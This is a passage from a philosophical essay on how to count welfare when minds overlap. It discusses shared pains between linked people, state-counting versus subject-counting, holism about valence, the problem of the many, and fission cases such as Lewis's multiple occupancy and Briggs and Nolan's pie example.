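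Roelofs drops the second condition and accepts that any unified set of experiences is a subject in a minimal sense, though usually not a person. A feeling of hunger and a single sound would then together have a subject of their own. Mørch replies that she cannot conceive of a unified bundle with nothing further attached to it and no subject who has it, but she can easily conceive of her current visual experiences without a further subject who has only those. She concludes that both conditions belong in the definition.

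Her test leaves room for a compromise, however. It suggests that meeting both conditions is enough to make a subject and that meeting only the first is not, but a condition of intermediate strength might also be enough. Suppose that a bundle is a complete subject if its experiences are all unified with each other and nothing outside it is unified with *every* experience in it. The sawdust and the throbbing together pass, because the coffee is not unified with the sawdust. The throbbing and the coffee together pass for the same reason. The throbbing alone fails, because the sawdust is unified with it. Anna and Ben are then two subjects who share one throbbing, and no smaller bundle counts as a subject.

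Under this compromise, the throbbing is unified with the sawdust and with the coffee, but the sawdust and the coffee are not unified with each other. The partial unity view of split brains has the same structure, and some philosophers object that nobody can imagine what such a consciousness would be like. Schechter replies that nobody can imagine having two separate streams of consciousness either. People imagine experiences from a single point of view, and both proposals involve more than one.

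The compromise also doesn't allow for every kind of connected mind. If a hive mind had all of Anna's experiences, unified with each other and with many more, Anna's own bundle would no longer be complete, and she would not be a subject. To remain one, she would need at least one experience that was not unified with everything in the hive. Mørch's argument therefore counts more strongly against minds that lie wholly inside other minds than against minds that partly overlap, as the Hogan twins' minds may.

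## Does a shared pain count once or twice?

Suppose Anna and Ben really share the throbbing in her hand. Subject-counters think this is twice as bad as the same pain in one subject, all else being equal. State-counters think the two cases are equally bad.

The proviso rules out side effects, such as a second person missing work. Javier-Castellanos (2021), in *Should the Number of Overlapping Experiencers Count?*, compares two people with equally painful migraines, one of whom will later divide into two people, and stipulates that both will lose their memories of the evening, so that only the pain itself matters. He also points out that both sides have to assume that the reasons for relieving several pains add up, though they disagree about what to add. A rule to relieve the greater pain implies that a doctor should treat a pain of 30 units before a pain of 20, but it doesn't settle whether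 to treat one pain of 30 or two separate pains of 20. Most people would relieve the two, and both sides need the assumption to reach that answer.

The disagreement matters outside utilitarianism too. Briggs and Nolan (2015) observe in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* that Kantians and virtue ethicists can face the same sort of problem if they accept that helping more people is better than helping fewer.

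### Why count the people in pain?

Suppose a clinic has enough anaesthetic either to numb the hand that Anna and Ben share or to treat two strangers. The shared pain has a severity of 10, and each stranger has a separate pain of 6. A state-counter, who counts the shared pain once, compares 10 with 12 and treats the strangers. Yet Anna and Ben are each in more pain than either stranger, so if each is paired with a stranger, the untreated person in each pair is the one suffering more. Roelofs and Sebo, who ultimately favour state-counting, concede that a result like this seems unfair to the connected people.

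However, a choice can be unfair without making the outcome worse. A state-counter could say that the strangers' pains are worse in total but that Anna and Ben still have two separate claims to relief. Cutter avoids this complication in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* by asking, if one person is in intense pain, wouldn't it be worse to make another person feel the same token pain? Suppose the surgeon switches on the link after the hammer has fallen, and Ben goes from comfort to agony. If his agony is the same token as Anna's, and nothing else about him has changed, a state-counter has to say that things are no worse than before, which is very hard to believe.

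Javier-Castellanos, drawing on work by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, argues that it is fetishistic to care about the number of pains rather than the number of sufferers. Pains are bad because they are bad for whoever has them, so someone who counts pains treats them as important in themselves, as a miser treats money, when they are important only because of their effect on someone. Cutter likewise complains that state-counting turns subjects into "value receptacles", which matter only for the valuable experiences they hold.

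The image of the receptacle goes back at least to the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, who compared people to buckets into which happiness can be poured. Briggs and Nolan note that someone who accepts this comparison still has to decide how to add up happiness across buckets. If two buckets overlapped and some of the water was in both, adding the two readings would count that water twice. So the comparison seems to favour state-counting, and people who find state-counting repugnant can reasonably take this as a reason to drop the comparison.

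The charge of fetishism needs a further premise. Someone can agree that a pain is bad only because it is bad for Anna and for Ben, and still ask why being bad for both makes it twice as bad overall. With two separate pains the answer is obvious, because there are two bad things. With one shared pain, the subject-counter has to claim that badness for Anna and badness for Ben add up even though both come from a single event. Cutter's question makes this claim very plausible but does not prove it.

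### Larger people and the problem of the many

The best case for counting states starts from the problem of the many, a puzzle that the philosopher Peter Unger introduced in 1980 and later applied to people. A cloud has no sharp edge, so millions of slightly different collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud. Either there are millions of clouds where people see one, or something must single out one candidate.

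*Materialism and Mental Manyism* (Segal, 2025) makes an argument about people that resembles the earlier one about a global workspace with one neuron removed. If a person is a material object, very many other objects in the same place differ from that person by only a few particles. If the person is conscious, so are those objects. Segal regards this conclusion, called manyism, as absurd.

Manyism is a problem only because larger people contain more overlapping subjects than smaller people do. Suppose, for illustration, that each way of leaving out at most two of a body's removable pieces picks out a different subject. A body with 10 such pieces then contains 56 subjects and one with 20 contains 211, so doubling the size almost quadruples the number of subjects. With trillions of cells, the difference would be enormous.

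The philosopher Jonathan Simon calls the resulting difficulty the "hard problem of the many". It uses a principle he names Hedonic Beneficence, which says that if two options relieve pain equally well but one helps more experiencers, and nothing else distinguishes them, one ought to choose the option that helps more. When a hammer hits a large person and a small one equally hard, this principle implies that the large person should get the painkiller, because more subjects are in pain there. Segal adds that a surgeon with one kidney to transplant would have to prefer the patient with the greater surface area, and that somebody deciding whether to bungee jump would have to treat the risk as if millions of other people would die in the same accident.

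Cutter argues that some moral verdicts would change even if everybody contained the same number of subjects. Many people think that we must keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good, but may break it to prevent a disaster. If each person contains a million subjects, sparing someone a minor pain spares a million subjects that pain, which may be enough to justify breaking the promise.

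Simon takes these results to refute manyism, and materialism along with it, since materialism seems to lead to manyism. Subject-counters can agree with him and deny that the extra subjects exist. To keep materialism as well, they could treat "conscious" as a vague word like "cloud" or "tree". However one makes "tree" precise, exactly one of the candidates in a given place is a tree. Segal doubts that this works for "conscious", because consciousness doesn't seem to have borderline cases; even someone who feels woozy is definitely feeling something. The exclusion postulate of Integrated Information Theory would also eliminate the extra subjects, but it would rule out the sharing between Anna and Ben too.

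It seems odd to choose a theory of consciousness because of how it affects the distribution of painkillers. Cutter compares this to concluding that recycling must help the environment because otherwise nobody would have a duty to recycle. But he thinks such reasoning is sometimes legitimate when the moral belief is basic enough. His example is a theory on which people are masses of atoms that stop existing whenever they lose a part. If it were true, nobody could be bound by a promise made last month, and it would be reasonable to count that against the theory. This is a fair defence, but it only helps if the problem cannot be solved more easily by changing how one counts pains.

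### An arm, a body and a scale

A state-counter has a simple answer to the hard problem of the many. The subjects in the large person share one pain, the subjects in the small person share another, and the two pains are equally bad.

Sutton (2014), in *The Supervenience Solution to the Too-Many-Thinkers Problem*, gives a reason to expect this. If a woman's body weighs 150 pounds and her arm weighs 9, the scale reads 150 when she steps on it, not 159, because the arm's 9 pounds are already included in the body's 150. Sutton calls a quantity *non-summative* when the correct total for two things is the sum of their amounts minus whatever they share. Here the total is 150 + 9 − 9 = 150 pounds.

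She argues that thinking works the same way whenever two thinkers share the physical basis of their thoughts. Her argument depends on *supervenience*. One thing supervenes on another if the first cannot change unless the second does. The calories in a drink, for example, supervene on its ingredients and their quantities. An object can become part of a larger one while its own parts and their arrangement stay exactly the same. Whatever supervenes on those parts can't double when this happens, because it would have changed without any change in the parts. So if a pain supervenes on certain activity in a brain, including that activity in a second thinker doesn't produce a second pain.

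This argument shows that there is one pain, but not that the pain counts once, and Sutton doesn't claim that it does. She leaves the utilitarian calculation to ethicists, though her "first-pass response" is to count the pains rather than the beings that share them.

Subject-counters can also appeal to a qualification in one of Sutton's footnotes. The argument applies to thoughts and amounts of thinking, but not to the fact that a particular object has a particular property. The fact that Anna has a property depends on Anna, and the fact that Ben has it depends on Ben, so the two facts have different bases. If the bad thing is the pain itself, there is only one, but if the bad thing is that somebody is in pain, there are two such facts, and the comparison with weight doesn't rule out adding them. The disagreement between subject-counters and state-counters is largely about which of these is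 the bad thing.

State-counters also face their own version of the problem of the many. Suppose that a pain is a brain event made up of a vast number of smaller events. If we leave out the movement of one particle, what remains seems to be a pain as well. Each head would then contain a huge number of overlapping pains, and a larger head would presumably contain more. Cutter, who raises this objection, adds that on another common theory, an experience just is a subject's having a certain property at a certain time. On that theory, two subjects always have two experiences, so Anna and Ben could not share a pain and there would be two pains to count.

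### Counting what is almost identical

*No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* (Roelofs 2024) defends manyism by changing how one counts. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis's discussion of the problem of clouds. Two overlapping clouds that differ by a few droplets aren't strictly identical, but they are *almost identical*, and people ordinarily count almost identical things as one. Someone who says there are three clouds in the sky is right by this everyday standard, even if strict counting would give millions.

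Roelofs applies this to Hedonic Beneficence, which he thinks is true only if "the number of experiencers" means the number we get by treating almost identical experiencers as one. The large person and the small person then each count once. Everyday morality doesn't settle whether to count strictly, because people ordinarily assume that both methods give the same answer. Roelofs counts experiences the same way, so a pain and the same pain minus one particle's movement also count as one.

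Segal replies that he sees no reason to count in this way when deciding whom to help. He admits that everyday morality doesn't require strict counting, but he is convinced that strict counting is overwhelmingly plausible once somebody raises the question.

Roelofs's position seems stronger. Strict counting is plausible for ordinary people because one can suffer while another is content, and they can want different things. Neither is true of subjects who differ by a few particles. Sutton similarly argues that someone who asks how many thinkers were in the Vienna Circle wants to know how many separate mental lives there were, not whether each philosopher's brain was an additional thinker.

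Subject-counters can also count by almost-identity, treating almost identical subjects as one. Anna and Ben share one sensation and almost nothing else, so they count as two subjects and their pain counts twice. The overlapping subjects in a single body are almost identical, so their pain counts once. This rule gives the intuitive result in both cases without counting states.

The rule works less well between these extremes. In a long chain of subjects, each may be almost identical to the next while the first and last are very different. There is then no clear answer to how many subjects the chain contains. The rule also doesn't help when a large mind contains very small ones. According to constitutive panpsychism, a person's experiences consist of much simpler experiences belonging to tiny parts of the brain, and a particle is not almost identical to a person. If those simple experiences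 are themselves unpleasant, a subject-counter who accepts this theory may have to count an enormous number of additional sufferers whenever someone stubs a toe.

Brian Tomasik, a writer on the ethics of suffering, worried about such cases in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* (2015). He doubts that minds come in separate units and considers several ways for utilitarians to deal with this, but finds none very promising. For now, he picks out the most salient systems at each salient level of organisation and adds up their welfare, an approach he calls "kludgey".

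### Counting states, with holism

Roelofs and Sebo think one can keep state-counting and still explain why Anna and Ben's case seems to contain two bad things. They begin by noticing that most people want to count subjects when minds overlap only slightly, but states when minds overlap almost completely. A good theory would account for both reactions without switching between two rules.

Their solution combines state-counting with holism about valence, the view that an experience is good or bad mostly through what it contributes to a subject's whole mental state. Anna and Ben share the throbbing but have separate minds. The throbbing makes each person's whole experience unpleasant, and these are two different states, so a state-counter counts two. The overlapping subjects in the large person share practically everything, including the whole experience to which the pain contributes, so a state-counter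 counts only one.

Holism can be strong or weak. According to strong holism, no part of a sensory experience is pleasant or unpleasant by itself. A throbbing sensation only tends to make any experience that contains it unpleasant. Someone might believe this because they think that an aversive sensation becomes conscious suffering only through further mental processes. According to weak holism, the throbbing is somewhat unpleasant by itself, but much or most of what is bad about being hit lies in other states that the blow produces. These include a frustrated desire not to be hit, fear of another blow, a bad memory, and anxiety about what an injured hand will mean for work and relationships. Anna and Ben have separate desires, fears and memories.

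Simple arithmetic shows how much the strength of holism matters. Let *s* be the badness of the part of the experience that the subjects share, *u* the badness of the part that each has separately, and *n* the number of subjects. A state-counter counts the shared part once and each subject's separate part once, which gives *s* + *nu*. A subject-counter adds up everything each subject feels, which gives *n*(*s* + *u*). These formulas are only illustrations, since a thoroughgoing holist would doubt that the badness of an experience divides neatly into parts. In the following examples, two subjects each feel a pain with a total badness of 10.

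| | Shared part (*s*) | Separate part (*u*) | State-counting | Subject-counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong holism | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Weak holism | 2 | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| All the badness is shared | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The two totals differ by (*n* − 1)*s*. For Anna and Ben, they are identical under strong holism, but under weak holism state-counting gives 90% of the subject-counting total. That percentage falls as more people join, but never below the proportion of the badness that is separate. With a thousand people and the same values of *s* and *u*, state-counting gives 8,002 and subject-counting gives 10,000. For the overlapping subjects in a single body, almost none of the badness is separate, so state-counting gives roughly 10 however many subjects there are.

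The clinic's choice also changes. With a shared part of 2 and separate parts of 8, a state-counter compares 18 for Anna and Ben with 12 for the two strangers, and numbs the hand. But some unfairness remains whenever the strangers' pains are each between 9 and 10. If each were 9.5, the strangers' total would be 19, and they would get the anaesthetic even though Anna and Ben were each in slightly more pain. Roelofs and Sebo accept that weak holism vindicates the intuition only in part, and reply that moral intuitions may not be so fine-grained. That is a fair reply for a difference of half a unit, which nobody could detect, but it is less satisfying as a point of principle, because the weaker the holism, the wider the range of cases in which the unfairness returns.

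### Is unpleasantness really holistic?

Holists can use the Hogan twins' experience of ketchup as a model. One twin liked it and the other hated it, so it seems odd to ask whether the taste itself was good or bad. Experiences that "hurt so good" also support holism. People seek out horror films and tragedies, and a painful climb can make reaching the summit more worthwhile. In such cases, something ordinarily unpleasant is part of an experience that is pleasant overall.

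These examples show that context matters, but they are compatible with weak holism and even with the view that each ingredient has a fixed value. Fear at a horror film might be unpleasant in itself but outweighed by the excitement. Strong holism requires the further claim that the fear contributes no unpleasantness of its own.

Research on mental modules, systems that do one job largely without influence from the rest of the mind, may threaten holism. The philosophers Casser and Clarke argue that a dedicated module produces pain. Roelofs and Sebo reply that this argument concerns pain as a sensation. Casser and Clarke allow that beliefs and emotions can make a pain more or less bearable, which suggests that its unpleasantness arises at least partly outside the module. Roelofs and Sebo concede that their kind of holism would face a serious problem if unpleasantness itself turned out to be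 modular.

Even if holism is false, two people who share a sensation might have two unpleasant states. Suppose each brain has its own module for unpleasantness, which responds to the shared sensation and to nothing else in either mind. Anna's module makes her suffer and Ben's makes him suffer, so a state-counter would count two states. If there were instead one module, in the region the two brains share, there would be one unpleasant state with two owners. A state-counter's answer therefore depends on where the unpleasantness arises, and holism is one reason among others to think that it arises separately. Attitudinalists about valence could reach the same result.

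### What if the pain is bad in itself?

Critics of holism can point to pains whose badness seems to lie entirely in how they feel. The pain of a severe burn is terrible even for someone who isn't worried about next week's work. Roelofs and Sebo suggest that such people just can't stop the pain from making their whole experience bad. With enough training in meditation, or some future change to the brain, a person might feel the same pain and be indifferent to it.

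This explanation is possible, but it isn't strong evidence. Some changes in a person's state of mind might alter the pain itself rather than their response to it, so it would be hard to show that the meditator was feeling the same pain as before. And even if a person can be indifferent to pain, it doesn't follow that when someone does mind it, their suffering isn't part of the sensation they share with someone else.

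Intense pain is also a particular problem for the reconciliation, because it tends to leave little else in a person's mind. Suppose an extreme shared pain has a badness of 90, and Anna and Ben each have a further 10 of their own, so that each suffers 100. Subject-counting gives a total of 200 and state-counting gives 110. The state-counting total is only 55% of the subject-counting total, compared with 90% for the milder blow in the earlier example. As the shared pain makes up more of what each person suffers, the state-counting total gets closer to half the subject-counting total, and these are the cases in which leaving out one of the sufferers seems least acceptable.

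A holist could reply that agony also brings terror and despair, and that each person's terror is separate. If so, the separate part of their experience grows along with the shared part. A holist could also reply that two minds entirely filled by one pain overlap so much that people should no longer trust their sense that there are two victims. These replies are in some tension, because the second relies on a large overlap and the first implies that there isn't one. Which is better depends on how intense pain works in the brain and how far the link between the two brains extends.

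### Does holism explain the intuition or replace it?

The original case was supposed to contain one severe pain that belongs to two people. On the holist's description, it contains one shared sensation and two separate episodes of suffering, which subject-counters would also count as two. Subject-counters and state-counters disagree about how to count a single unpleasant state that two people share, and the holist still counts any such state once.

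In answer to Cutter's question, a strong holist can say that things get worse when the surgeon switches on the link, because Ben acquires an unpleasant experience of his own. But if the unpleasantness is part of what Anna and Ben share, the holist has to say that Ben's new suffering adds nothing to the total. Many people's intuitions probably won't change just because the unpleasantness is now counted as shared.

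Roelofs and Sebo can reasonably reply that people imagine being in pain from their own point of view, with all their usual fears and wishes. When people try to imagine that Ben shares Anna's unpleasantness but has no reaction of his own, they may be unable to, and may add the reaction without noticing. If so, holism explains the intuition, and the stipulated case is too strange to be good evidence. This reply is plausible for a blow to the hand, but it would be less convincing if people still had the intuition after carefully considering simple minds with few reactions of any kind.

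Holism also gives only a partial answer to the charge of fetishism. The holist can agree that the throbbing is bad because of what it does to a whole mind. But the holist then counts a larger state, the person's total experience, and Javier-Castellanos could repeat that this state is bad only because it is bad for the person. The answer may be good enough in practice, since separate total experiences usually belong to separate people.

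Roelofs and Sebo also defend their view as flexible. State-counting gives sensible results whether or not manyism or panpsychism is true, while subject-counters seem to have to reject either these theories or some strong intuitions. This is an advantage, but a smaller one than it seems, because subject-counters who count by almost-identity can also accommodate manyism, though panpsychism remains harder for them.

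There are also positions between the two. *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, lists as an open question how to weigh the number of subjects of an experience, and how much they overlap, against the number of token experiences. Each additional owner of a shared pain might add some fraction of its badness. A fraction of zero would be state-counting, and a fraction of one would be subject-counting. A fraction close to one for Anna and Ben and close to zero for almost identical subjects would fit both intuitions without any assumption about valence. But such a fraction would need a justification beyond fitting the intuitions, and it would have to avoid sudden jumps in value as overlap grows.

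### Bad for whom?

The choice between counting subjects and counting states resembles an older disagreement about value. On a *person-affecting* view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. On an *impersonal* view, an outcome can be better because it contains more happiness or less suffering, even if no one is better off. Counting subjects fits naturally with the first view, since both start with individuals, and counting states with the second, since both start with the amount of good and bad in the world.

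These views only tend to go together. Someone could hold a person-affecting view and still count states, by treating value as Sutton treats weight. The shared pain would be bad to degree 10 for Anna and for Ben, but also only to degree 10 overall, just as the arm and the body each have their own weight but the arm adds to the total only once. Someone could also hold an impersonal view and count subjects, by thinking it impersonally good for as many subjects as possible to feel as much pleasure as possible, whether or not they share it.

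The person-affecting state-counter's position is consistent but has an awkward consequence. Most people accept that a change makes things worse if it makes somebody worse off and nobody better off. When the surgeon switches on the link and all the unpleasantness is shared, Ben is worse off and Anna is unaffected, yet the state-counter's total stays at 10. The state-counter must therefore reject the principle, at least for shared states. The comparison with weight doesn't help here, because nothing is worse off when an arm turns out to be part of a body. An impersonal state-counter must also reject the principle, but may find this easier to accept, because they already allow that the value of an outcome can differ from its value for particular people.

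Welfarism doesn't settle whether a shared pain counts once or twice. *Whole-Life Welfarism* (Bramble 2014) defines it as the view that something is good or bad only if it is good or bad for somebody. This requires every bad thing to have at least one victim, but it doesn't imply that a shared pain is worse because it has two. Roelofs and Sebo suggest that their argument for state-counting lends some support to impersonal views, to the extent that the two go together. The support is slight, because anyone who already firmly holds a person-affecting view can instead take Ben's case as evidence against state-counting.

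### Shared desires

Welfare may involve more than pain and pleasure. On desire-based theories, a person's life goes better when they get what they want. If Anna and Ben each want the local library to stay open, keeping it open satisfies two desires. If the surgeon's link gave them a single token desire for this, a state-counter would count one satisfied desire, while a subject-counter would count two people who got what they wanted.

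Holism is more plausible for desires than for pains, because what a desire means for someone's life depends heavily on what else they believe, want and intend. Suppose Anna wants the library to stay open and has built her plans around working there. Ben shares this desire, but he wants even more for the town to spend the money on a clinic he needs. Keeping the library open is very good for Anna. For Ben, it satisfies one desire but frustrates a stronger one, and may leave him worse off overall. Counting their shared desire as satisfied, whether once or twice, would leave out most of what matters to either of them.

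Desires also raise the question for minds that may feel nothing. *Mind and Value* notes that some philosophers think certain kinds of desire or agency are enough to make a being matter morally, even without consciousness. If they are right, two friends who jointly intend to go for a walk raise a similar problem. If rain keeps them at home, we could count two disappointed friends, or two disappointed friends and a disappointed pair. Counting the pair as well seems excessive, and a state-counter can explain why, since the pair's desire consists of the two friends' desires and the rain frustrates no further desire.

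## How should welfare be counted when minds split or merge?

Anna and Ben share a sensation while the rest of their lives stays separate. Two people might instead share a whole life up to a certain day and live apart afterwards. Philosophers call the division of one person into two *fission* and the merging of two into one *fusion*. Nobody has undergone either, but both are hard cases for the proposal that combines state-counting with holism. Before a split, the two people have no separate fears, plans or memories for a shared pain to contribute to.

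Philosophers usually introduce fission with a brain transplant. If surgeons moved Clara's brain into a new body, most philosophers would say that Clara woke up in that body. If the surgeons moved only one hemisphere and destroyed the other, and the person who woke had all of Clara's memories and character, that person would still seem to be Clara. Suppose instead that they moved both hemispheres, each into its own body. The two people who woke, Lefty and Righty, would have equally good claims to be Clara, but they couldn't both be identical to her, because they aren't identical to each other.

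Noonan's *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics* (2023) contrasts two responses. Parfit held that Clara stops existing if she has two equally good successors, though she would have survived with only one. He concluded that strict survival isn't what people should care about, since Clara would gain nothing by having the surgeons destroy half her brain. On David Lewis's *multiple occupancy* view, nobody stops existing, because two people were in Clara's body all along and the operation separates them.

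Lewis reaches this conclusion by dividing lives into *person-stages*, each of which is a person as they are at one time or for a very short while. Stages belong to one person when some relation holds between them, such as continuity of memory and character. For Lewis, a person is a collection of stages that all stand in this relation to each other and that isn't part of any larger collection of the same kind. Clara's stages together with Lefty's form one such collection, and Clara's together with Righty's form another. The two persons share Clara's stages, as two bus routes can share a road through town before they diverge.

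### A pie and a hundred people

On Lewis's view, the number of people who feel a pain today can depend on an operation next week. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* explains what this implies for anyone who wants to maximize the sum of each person's welfare.

In the main example from *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, six people are about to share a cherry pie. A first slice gives its eater 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie gives 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63. Equal slices produce 192 units in total and are clearly best. Then one eater mentions having an appointment next week to be divided by doctors into a hundred people. If Lewis is right, a hundred people already share that eater's body. If they get the whole pie, the other five eaters lose 160 units in total, but each of the hundred gains 31, or 3,100 in all. Even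 the last slice should go to them, because it gives them 100 units between them and its owner loses only 32.

Maximising the average leads to the same choice. The paper's online draft gives averages of 16 for equal slices and 29.52 for the unequal division, but these don't follow from its figures. The average across all 105 people is 32 with equal slices and 60 if the hundred get everything.

None of this depends on what happens after the split. Everyone can agree that teaching Clara French before her operation is worth more than usual, because two later people will speak it, but the pie is digested and forgotten before the doctors begin. The five lose because they are outnumbered, not because the eater in the chair enjoys pie more than anyone else. This makes the eater different from the "utility monster" imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick, a creature that gets far more out of resources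 than other people do.

State-counters avoid the result, since the hundred people share a single enjoyment of 63 units. Subject-counters who treat almost identical subjects as one can avoid it only sometimes. They would count the hundred people as one if the split comes in the last week of a long life, because the people then share nearly all their stages, but as a hundred if it comes at the age of twenty, because they will then lead mostly different lives. The value of eating the pie today would therefore depend on how long the doctors wait before splitting the person.

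### Why not count the people at the table?

Lewis himself had an explanation of why there seem to be six people at the table. He suggested that when people count persons at a particular time, they treat two persons as one if they share a stage at that time. The hundred share a stage at dinner, so the correct answer to "How many are eating?" is six.

Briggs and Nolan reply that Lewis's rule doesn't help with the total, because a consequentialist wants to make the world better overall, not just at one time. The rule gives a number only for a particular time. It gives six during dinner and 105 after the operation, but no number for history as a whole.

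Suppose Clara's life before the split contains 50 units of welfare, and Lefty's and Righty's separate lives add 20 and 30. On Lewis's view there are two whole lives, worth 70 and 80, which makes 150. This total includes the first 50 units twice, and knowing that we should count only one person before the split doesn't tell us which life to remove them from. We could avoid the double counting by adding up welfare period by period, with one person before the split and two afterwards, which gives 50 + 20 + 30 = 100. But we would then be adding up the welfare of person-stages rather than persons, which is a different theory of what to add up.

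### Methuselah's birthday

Under Lewis's definition, people can also overlap without any surgery. He imagined a Methuselah who lives for 969 years and changes at the ordinary human rate, so that after 137 years nothing remains of his earlier memories, ambitions and character. If two stages belong to one person only when they are within 137 years of each other, every stretch of 137 years is a different person. At midnight on his 300th birthday, one of these people is finishing a life that began at age 163 and another is starting a life that will end at age 437. If time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many others are partway through their lives.

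Suppose someone could bring Methuselah a cake for free. If all the lives in his body are worth living, their total welfare is already infinite and the cake leaves it infinite, so adding up welfare gives no reason to bring it. Briggs and Nolan observe that a weaker principle does give a reason, since the cake is good for some people and bad for nobody. But suppose the cake brings 10 units of pleasure tonight and 20 units of indigestion in the morning. The weaker principle then doesn't settle whether to bring the cake, because a few of Methuselah's people end before morning and get only the pleasure, while a few others begin after tonight's pleasure and get only the indigestion.

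Some theories of infinite value compare two outcomes by looking at larger and larger finite groups of people. These theories require a way to go through the population one person after another. Methuselah's people are too numerous to list this way, and between any two of them there is a third.

Taking an average works better at first. We could weight people so that those who begin in one decade together count as much as those who begin in any other. Almost everyone present at the party is also present the next morning, so the cake lowers the average, which is surely the right answer. But if Methuselah changed more slowly as he aged, weighting people by when they begin would give a different average from weighting them by when they end, and it is unclear which to use. The average also ignores the welfare of Bill and Ted, two guests with ordinary lives of seventy years, because they are only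 two people among infinitely many. It would therefore be worthwhile for both of them to spend years in misery in a diamond mine if the diamond gave Methuselah the slightest pleasure.

Someone could deny that Methuselah is many people by saying that stages belong to the same person whenever a chain of related stages connects them. His stage at 10 is related to his stage at 110, which is related to his stage at 210, so all three would belong to one person. Briggs and Nolan answer with a case in which a person splits repeatedly. The first split happens after a minute, the second half a minute later, the third a quarter of a minute after that, and so on. After two minutes there are infinitely many people, and on Lewis's view they were all there at the start.

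A state-counter can evaluate the birthday party without a theory of infinity. There is one pleasure of 10 and one stomach ache of 20, so the cake does more harm than good.

### Splitting people to raise the total

Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Total utilitarians seem to have to accept it. Briggs and Nolan describe a version of it that uses fission.

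Suppose a patient at the end of a long and happy life has a week to live, and the hospital has a machine that splits people. The machine doesn't make anybody live longer, and everyone who comes out of it has chronic pain, which gets worse with each pass. Say the patient's life so far is worth 100 and the last week would otherwise add nothing. After one pass, there are two people, each with pain worth −49. After an immediate second pass, there are four, each with pain worth −74.

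| Passes through the machine | People | Value of each whole life | Sum over persons | Sum over stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 51 | 102 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 26 | 104 | −196 |

The sum over persons rises only because the same happy decades are counted again for each new person. A doctor who wanted to maximise that sum would have to keep using the machine, even though it produces only pain. In Parfit's original case, the additional people at least have lives worth living that they would otherwise have missed. Briggs and Nolan argue that everybody in the hospital is worse off than they would have been, because each of them would otherwise have been the one unsplit patient. This is awkward for anyone whose reason for counting subjects is that pains are bad *for* someone, since counting subjects here favours an option that is bad for every one of them.

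One reply is that all these people exist whether or not the split happens, so the happy decades are counted just as often without the machine. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* shows a problem with this reply. Suppose Clara will have a life worth −100 if nobody splits her. If surgeons split her immediately, Lefty and Righty will have lives worth −99 each. On the revised view, Lefty and Righty would each have had a life worth −100 without the split, so the split is better for both of them, even though it nearly doubles the amount of suffering.

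### Counting stages and other ways out

Briggs and Nolan think consequentialists have a more promising reply, which is to add up the welfare of person-stages rather than persons. There are six stages at the table, and equal slices produce the higher total, 192 to 63. Adding up welfare by stages fits naturally with state-counting, because a stage shared by a hundred people has its pleasures only once.

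The main objection comes from Michael Slote and David Velleman, who deny that the value of a life is just the sum of its moments. Velleman compares a life that rises from misery to contentment with one whose moments are just as good and bad but come in the reverse order. Many people think the first life is better, though adding up the stages makes them equal. Someone who counts welfare by stages can reply that people unwittingly imagine more happiness in the improving life, or that how well off someone is at one stage depends partly on the stages that follow.

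The second reply amounts to holism across time, and it allows a little double counting. Clara's hard years as a student might lead to success for Lefty and failure for Righty, giving the same years a different meaning in each life. Counting those two meanings separately is reasonable. But a slice of pie hardly affects the shape of anyone's life, so this holism wouldn't justify giving a hundred people's worth of pie to one eater.

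Subject-counters could also reject multiple occupancy. If Clara stops existing and two new people replace her, there are three lives, worth 50, 20 and 30, and a sum over persons gives 100 without counting anything twice. Javier-Castellanos, who criticises state-counting, prefers the philosopher Theodore Sider's *stage theory*. On this theory, a person is a present stage, and what "will" happen to that person is what happens to later stages related to it in the right way. Only one person is then in the chair, whatever the doctors plan. So subject-counters can avoid the problem in the pie case if they give up Lewis's account of persons.

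A consequentialist could also accept the result. Perhaps overlapping people are the latest group to be wrongly ignored, just as Bentham and Mill had to persuade a sceptical public that everyone's welfare mattered. This comparison is weak because slaves had pains of their own that their masters ignored, whereas the hundred people at the table have no pleasure that the other five have overlooked. A better defence is that nobody should trust intuitions about such strange cases. But as Briggs and Nolan note, this defence fails if overlap is common. Overlapping people would be everywhere if, as some philosophers say, when a man loses a foot, the rest of his body, which was there all along, becomes a person in its own right who overlaps him.

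### Do both successors count in full?

Counting stages settles how to count welfare in the shared part of Clara's life, but the separate parts raise another question. Many person-affecting views give no positive weight to the happiness of extra people, roughly those who exist only because of the choice being made. Are Lefty and Righty extra people, or does their welfare count in full because they continue Clara's life?

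One compromise is to count each successor at half weight. Thornley argues against this with a case in which the original woman will have a life worth 80 if she isn't split. If she is split, she will have 10 before the operation and each successor will have 60 after it. At half weight, the split is worth 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, so it would be better not to go ahead. Thornley thinks going ahead is better for her. Suppose first that she has 10 before the operation and only one successor, Lefty, survives it, with 90. That is better for her than 80. Adding the other successor, Righty, with a life worth 10, can't make things worse for her; as Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" Replacing 90 and 10 with 60 and 60 then improves both the total and the distribution.

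The argument assumes that Clara's concern for Lefty shouldn't shrink because Righty exists. If she had a fixed amount of concern to divide between them, Righty's poor life could lower the average. Thornley replies with a powerful objection to averaging, a case in which Lefty alone would have a welfare of −100. Clara can make Righty exist too, with −10, but Lefty will then have −180. If she divides her concern equally, the average is −95, which counts as an improvement even though Lefty is much worse off and a second person suffers too.

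The philosopher Jacob Ross uses a similar average against Lewis. Suppose a man can have either one successor who suffers ten years of torture, or two successors, one of whom suffers ten years and the other nine, with a coin toss deciding which. If he will be one of the two, he can expect 9.5 years, so self-interest seems to favour the option with nearly twice as much torture in total. Noonan answers that on Lewis's view two people are present before the split and neither can yet single himself out as "I", so there is no single chooser to have this expectation. He argues that the second option just adds another person whose life is not worth living, which is no reason to choose it.

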